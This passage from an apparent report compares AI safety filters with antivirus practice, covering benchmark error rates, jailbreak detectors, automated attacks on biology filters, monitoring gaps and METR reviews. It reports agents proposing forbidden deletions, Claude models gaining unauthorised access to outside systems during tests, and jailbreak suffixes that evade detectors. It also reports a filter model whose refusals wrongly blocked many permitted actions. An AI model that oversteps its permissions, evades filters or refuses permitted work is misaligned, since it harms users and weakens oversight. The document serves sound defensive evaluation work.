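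| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False positives, original request | False positives, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the filters was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one. The samples were small, and decisions also varied between rounds. In three rounds on the same 24 forbidden actions, Claude Code's filter missed 13, 10 and 16.

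These miss rates are high partly because of how the benchmark defines a forbidden action. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of earlier commands. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets, but the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. A filter has no way to detect that restriction, but the user knows it and might notice a colleague's name in a permission prompt. The August experiment couldn't measure this advantage of human approval, because its commands were dangerous whatever the user intended.

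The added sentence reduced both misses and false positives. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code overstepped in 0% of scenarios when told what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when that statement was removed. Clear instructions therefore lower the base rate of harmful actions as well as the filter's error rates, though somebody has to think of the limits in advance and write them down.

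Yang and colleagues found that switching Claude Code's filter to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not fix it. Misses on the original requests fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but the new model refused to answer in the reasoning stage all 197 times, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Some of Codex's remaining misses also occur because its filter rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. In one round with the limits stated, the filter rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, nearly always because it judged the effects small or reversible. The threshold formula partly justifies this, because M is low for an action that is easy to undo. But a user who has written that the agent may delete only the user's own files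 would presumably still want the filter to stop it from deleting a colleague's.

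## Which lessons carry over from malware to AI filters

Defender and the filters on AI models both have to classify items before anyone knows what harm they will do. Most of the items are harmless, and attackers keep changing what they send to get through. Despite these similarities, an antivirus practice should carry over to AI only where the reasons it works also hold for text or for an agent's commands.

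Some researchers have borrowed from computer security. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) judged detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) by the standards of security research, citing TESSERACT and work on the base-rate fallacy. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a system that turns newly discovered attacks into signatures, much as antivirus companies do. But nobody seems to have compared AI filters with block at first sight. Any comparison below without a named source is a new, untested inference.

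### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Defender checks most files only on the PC, because most are plainly harmless and uploading them all would be wasteful. The same reasoning applies to AI traffic, and AI companies already use cascades. Anthropic has also used one to search old records, rather than to block anything, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first pass scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so Claude had to review only the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged.

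The later stages of a cascade can't catch what the first stage misses. For example, Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked a set in which the models also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident.

Defender has some protection against this problem because it keeps monitoring a program after it starts and can still stop it. A text filter can't take text back once it has reached the user, so its first stage should send suspicious items to the second stage more readily than Defender's does. That takes more computation but causes few extra wrong blocks if the second stage is good at recognizing harmless items.

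### Who should choose the threshold

Microsoft lets administrators choose among five protection levels. This makes sense largely because the organisation that chooses the level also bears most of the consequences. A hospital that picks a strict level must deal with more blocked programs, and one that picks a lenient level mainly puts its own computers at risk, although some malware spreads to other organisations.

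The same is true of many action filters. A company that lets an agent delete files on its own servers knows better than Anthropic or OpenAI what those files are worth. It is often true of text filters for violence or insults too, since an app for crime novelists and one for schoolchildren have good reasons to use different thresholds.

A user who chose a looser filter for questions about weapons such as nerve agents would get the convenience, while strangers would bear most of the risk. The company that runs the model therefore has to set the threshold for those questions. Verified access is the closest substitute for letting users choose, because the company relaxes the filter only when it has some evidence about who the user is.

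### Public tests that penalise false alarms

AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award for too many false alarms, so vendors can't do well simply by blocking more. This lesson carries over well to AI filters, because a company that publishes only the share of attacks it stops has an incentive to block more. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has already compared the built-in filters of three large AI platforms, counting both missed attacks and false alarms.

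False alarms are harder to define for AI filters than for malware blockers. Few people would dispute that a popular media player is harmless, but an AI company may block some harmless requests on purpose, as Anthropic does with penetration testing. A fair test could penalise blocks on plainly harmless questions and report the disputed ones separately.

The harmful half of the test is also harder to build for an AI filter. Antivirus labs can collect malware that is already circulating, but a test of a weapons filter needs dangerous questions and experts who can judge whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon. The testers can't publish the questions or the answers.

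### Testing on new attacks and real traffic

TESSERACT's rule that test files must be newer than training files makes sense for jailbreaks too. Once somebody finds a working trick, others apply it to hundreds of requests, so a random split puts the same trick in both the training and test sets. The rule is slightly harder to apply when a language model generated the training examples, as with Anthropic's text filters. An attack may have appeared in that model's own training data long before the model generated the example, so the relevant date is the date of that data.

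The harmless examples matter as much as the attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, along with a simple one that measures how unusual a prompt's wording is. They used 12 families of jailbreak and four small open models. For each detector, they set the threshold that 5% of a sample of harmless prompts would exceed. In one version the sample was 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. In the other it came from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. These are the results for a detector called MTK on other prompts from ToxicChat:

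| Model | Harmless prompts flagged, threshold from Dolly | Harmless prompts flagged, threshold from ToxicChat | Attacks caught, threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

When the threshold was set on curated prompts, the false-positive rate on real prompts was 2.3 to 5.4 times the target. Equally small samples of real prompts gave lower rates, so the small sample doesn't explain the excess. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of attacks caught on Llama-2 from 96.5% to 57.0%. A company that tuned its filter on curated prompts could publish a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate but be unable to achieve both in real use.

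At a target of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. These are research tools on small models, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how commercial filters perform. The problem with curated prompts probably extends beyond these tools, because ordinary users write differently from people who compose instructions for a dataset.

### Undoing wrong blocks

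Microsoft's update correcting the DigiCert false alarm also restored the deleted certificates. When an AI filter wrongly blocks text, the mistake is in one sense easier to undo, because the filter has deleted nothing and the user can ask again.

Corrections to an AI filter are harder to make general. If Microsoft clears a file, that file stays cleared for everyone. But clearing one question about vaccines doesn't clear the same question in different words, so the AI company has to change the filter itself. Raff and colleagues' method, in which each customer corrects a local copy of the detector, could suit an action filter, where an administrator might mark a particular server as trusted. It would be reckless for a weapons filter, because attackers could change their own copies to allow harmful requests.

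### Releasing filter updates in stages

The mass false alarms at McAfee and Microsoft are a good reason to try each update on a small share of customers first. AI filters also run centrally and serve many people, so a bad update could spread just as fast. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* proposes criteria an update must meet before release, to prevent new false positives. Its framework also keeps several versions in service, so engineers can test a new one on live traffic while the old one does the blocking.

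Another reason for caution is that an update written to stop one attack can let others through. Tehabsim and colleagues found this with MTK, which compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 examples, half of them harmful. On Llama-3, MTK caught only 0.2% of the attacks in a family called SAA. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful examples with prompts in the style of SAA and reset the threshold. MTK then caught all the SAA attacks, but its average detection rate for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%, and even SAA detection fell, from 43.8% to 32.4%. Engineers who tested the Llama-3 update only on SAA would have missed the drop in the other families.

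A short trial can reveal an error that sharply raises the overall flag rate, but it can miss one that affects only a small group. Suppose a filter normally flags 0.05% of requests, or about 50 in a trial of 100,000. An update that doubled the rate would flag about 100, far more than chance could explain. But if virologists send one request in 10,000, the trial contains only about ten of theirs. An update that flagged all ten would raise the total to about 60, which could easily be chance. The trial therefore has to count flags separately for the groups the filter is most likely to affect.

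Staging an update leaves everyone outside the trial exposed to the attack until the trial ends, and Bad Rabbit infected nine customers within 14 minutes. When an attack is already spreading, a company might reasonably skip the trial if it can withdraw the update quickly.

### Detonation and double meanings

Defender's hold is useful because detonating a file can produce new facts about it. Further analysis of a question about biology may reveal nothing new. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A filter could analyze a request for help with that for an hour and still not determine whether it came from a vaccine maker or an attacker.

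This weakens the case for holding uncertain requests longer. A second look helps when the first filter has misread the text, and most of what Anthropic's low-compute probe flags turns out to be acceptable. But it doesn't help when the doubt is about the person making the request. Verifying the person can help, but it takes too long to do while they wait for an answer, so the company has to do it in advance.

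Even a complete answer may not show whether a request was dangerous. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had classed as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of harm that somebody could act on. False alarms and misses are therefore harder to count for text than for files, which weakens any direct comparison between the error rates of an AI filter and an antivirus product.

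The difference is partly one of degree. A program that controls a computer remotely may behave exactly the same way for an IT department as for a thief. Agents' commands are somewhere in between. Running a command on a copy of the user's files can show what it would delete, so holding the command for that test could be worthwhile, even though the test can't show whether the user wanted those files deleted.

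### Verdicts that are hard to share

A verdict that comes after a file has run still protects other users, as it did with Bad Rabbit. This is part of the argument for letting files run before there is a verdict. The argument is much weaker for text, because the next attacker can send the same request in a different form.

Tehabsim and colleagues combined 850 different harmful requests with the SAA template, which ends in a string of characters meant to get past a model's safeguards. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of these prompts. When the researchers removed the string and left the requests unchanged, MTK caught 96.9%.

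Attackers can automate the search for such tricks. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system it had built to attack its own biological weapons filters. The company compared the system with people who had competed for bounties, using eight questions and three generations of the filters. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks to months. Outsiders may not have such a good system, and Anthropic can ban their accounts while they are still trying. Even so, a filter may be easier to beat than its record against people suggests.

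A list of hashes is of limited use for files too, because most malicious files appear on only one computer. In both fields, knowing a technique is more useful than having a record of one example. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company shares intelligence about misuse with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. This loosely resembles how Microsoft sends a verdict to every PC, though Anthropic doesn't make that comparison and its sharing is presumably much slower.

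### How bad each error is

A missed malicious file usually harms one computer or one organisation's network, whereas a missed request about a biological weapon might contribute to thousands of deaths. Defender's 90% threshold is therefore unsuitable for a weapons filter, as is its practice of allowing an item when time runs out. The formula behind the threshold still applies, but the loss from a miss is much larger.

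However, that loss is easy to exaggerate. Ransomware can start doing damage as soon as it runs, but someone with a dangerous answer still has to obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and avoid arrest. Suppose one missed answer in a million led to an attack that killed 100,000 people. Each miss would then cause 0.1 deaths on average, which is far worse than refusing to help with someone's homework but far less than 100,000 deaths. Much of what text filters look for, such as insults, carries no such risk, and the comparison with antivirus software is more accurate there.

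A wrong block can also be less disruptive with an AI filter, because the company can send the flagged request to a weaker model, while Defender can't replace a blocked program with a slightly less capable one. In Stewart's figures, false positives drove away more customers than misses did. That lesson is weaker for AI filters, because a user who still gets a decent answer has less reason to leave. A public test of AI filters should therefore penalise a useful fallback less than a refusal. Falling back helps less with action filters, because a command that deletes the wrong database does the same damage whichever model issues it.

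### What outsiders can check

AV-Comparatives can install Defender, give it 10,000 files and count the errors. Outsiders can do something similar with a public AI model, by sending it harmless questions or trying to get past its filters. But they can't see the rest of the traffic, so they can't estimate the base rate. They also can't tell whether the filter runs everywhere it should.

Anthropic had a serious gap of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's biological weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of flagged requests to review.

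Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in that period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people attacked the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a few conversations with a possible dual use but no clear misuse. The gap probably did little harm, but an outsider who tested the public product would have found the filters working. Anthropic concluded that other gaps it didn't know about were now more likely.

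METR, which assesses risks from AI models, has had more access than the public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The subject is much broader than filters, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers how the company monitors its agents and blocks some of their actions.

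METR's reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have viewed the monitoring too favourably and had no way to correct that view.

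For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. They could judge the company's arguments, but they had no independent data to check its measurements or look for incidents it had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing.

METR could publish less of what it found when it got more access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers get the conclusions but have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The extra access also allowed more specific criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),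 METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outside reviewers can also catch simple mistakes. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as negative. Such an error matters in a small survey, and a reader who saw only the totals probably could not have noticed it.

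*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, therefore thinks that producing and publishing more evidence is more urgent than verifying the existing claims. She accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants readers to be able to judge the evidence for themselves. A filter's errors are much easier to measure than the risk of losing control, so companies have less excuse for being vague about them.

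### A reporting template for an AI filter

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting a filter's actual false-positive rate on realistic traffic, and its detection rate for each family of attack at a stated, low false-positive rate. The template below adds items that the antivirus record suggests. The example is an imaginary biology filter over one month, and all the figures are invented:

| Item | Example |
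|---|---|
| Unit counted | One request together with its answer |
| Coverage | 10 million requests screened out of 10.2 million received, or 98% |
| Flag rate | 5,000 requests, or 0.05% |
| False positives | 400 of 500 randomly chosen flagged requests were harmless, which implies about 4,000 wrong blocks, or 0.04% of harmless requests |
| Misses | 24 of 300 attacks newer than the training data, or 8% (95% interval: 5% to 12%) |
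| Base rate | Between about 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 10,000 requests |
| Delay | 0.02 seconds for a typical request and 1.5 seconds or more for the slowest 1%; the filter blocks a request if it reaches no verdict |
| Repair time | Typically 3 days from a complaint to a corrected filter, and 24 days at worst |
| Results over time | The version released three months earlier missed 6% of new attacks at the time and misses 15% of today's |

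Coverage belongs in the table because a filter can't block requests that never reach it. If harmful requests are as common in the 2% of traffic that bypasses this filter as in the rest, the overall miss rate is about 10% instead of 8%.

The average false-positive rate of 0.04% is low, but it conceals large differences between users. Suppose that reviewers sort the 400 harmless requests in their sample by the kind of person who sent them, and multiply by ten to estimate the totals:

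| User group | Requests | Wrong blocks | False-positive rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 9,900,000 | 1,000 | 0.010% (0.008% to 0.012%) |
| Students and health workers | 90,000 | 900 | 1.0% (0.8% to 1.2%) |
| Biology researchers | 10,000 | 2,100 | 21% (19% to 23%) |

Researchers send one in a thousand requests but get more than half of the wrong blocks. A company often won't know its users' occupations, but it could use the account type or the subject of the conversation instead.

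The miss rate also needs to be broken down by attack technique. Suppose that 50 of the 300 test attacks used one technique and that the filter missed 20 of them, or 40% (95% interval: 28% to 54%), but only 4 of the other 250, or 1.6% (0.6% to 4%). Real attackers are likely to favour the technique that works, so the miss rate in practice could be much closer to 40% than to the overall 8%.

The same uncertainty affects the base rate. The reviewers' sample implies that the filter blocked about 1,000 harmful requests. If it caught 98.4% of all harmful requests, there were about 1,020, or roughly 1 in 10,000 requests. If it caught only 60%, there were about 1,670, or 1 in 6,000.

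These figures are a starting point for deciding whether the filter is worth having. It makes four wrong blocks for every harmful request it stops, so it is better than no filter if a miss is more than four times as bad as a wrong block. But if only 20 of the harmful requests it stopped came from researchers, a miss would have to be more than 105 times as bad as a wrong block to justify filtering their requests this way. A company that thinks misses are less serious than that should relax the filter for researchers whose identity it has verified.

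Publishing some of this would help attackers, especially the name of the technique that works 40% of the time. The company could publish the overall miss rate and give the breakdown by technique to an outside evaluator, who could report whether any technique's success rate exceeds an agreed limit. The number of wrong blocks in each user group is of little use to an attacker, so the company has no similar reason to keep it secret.
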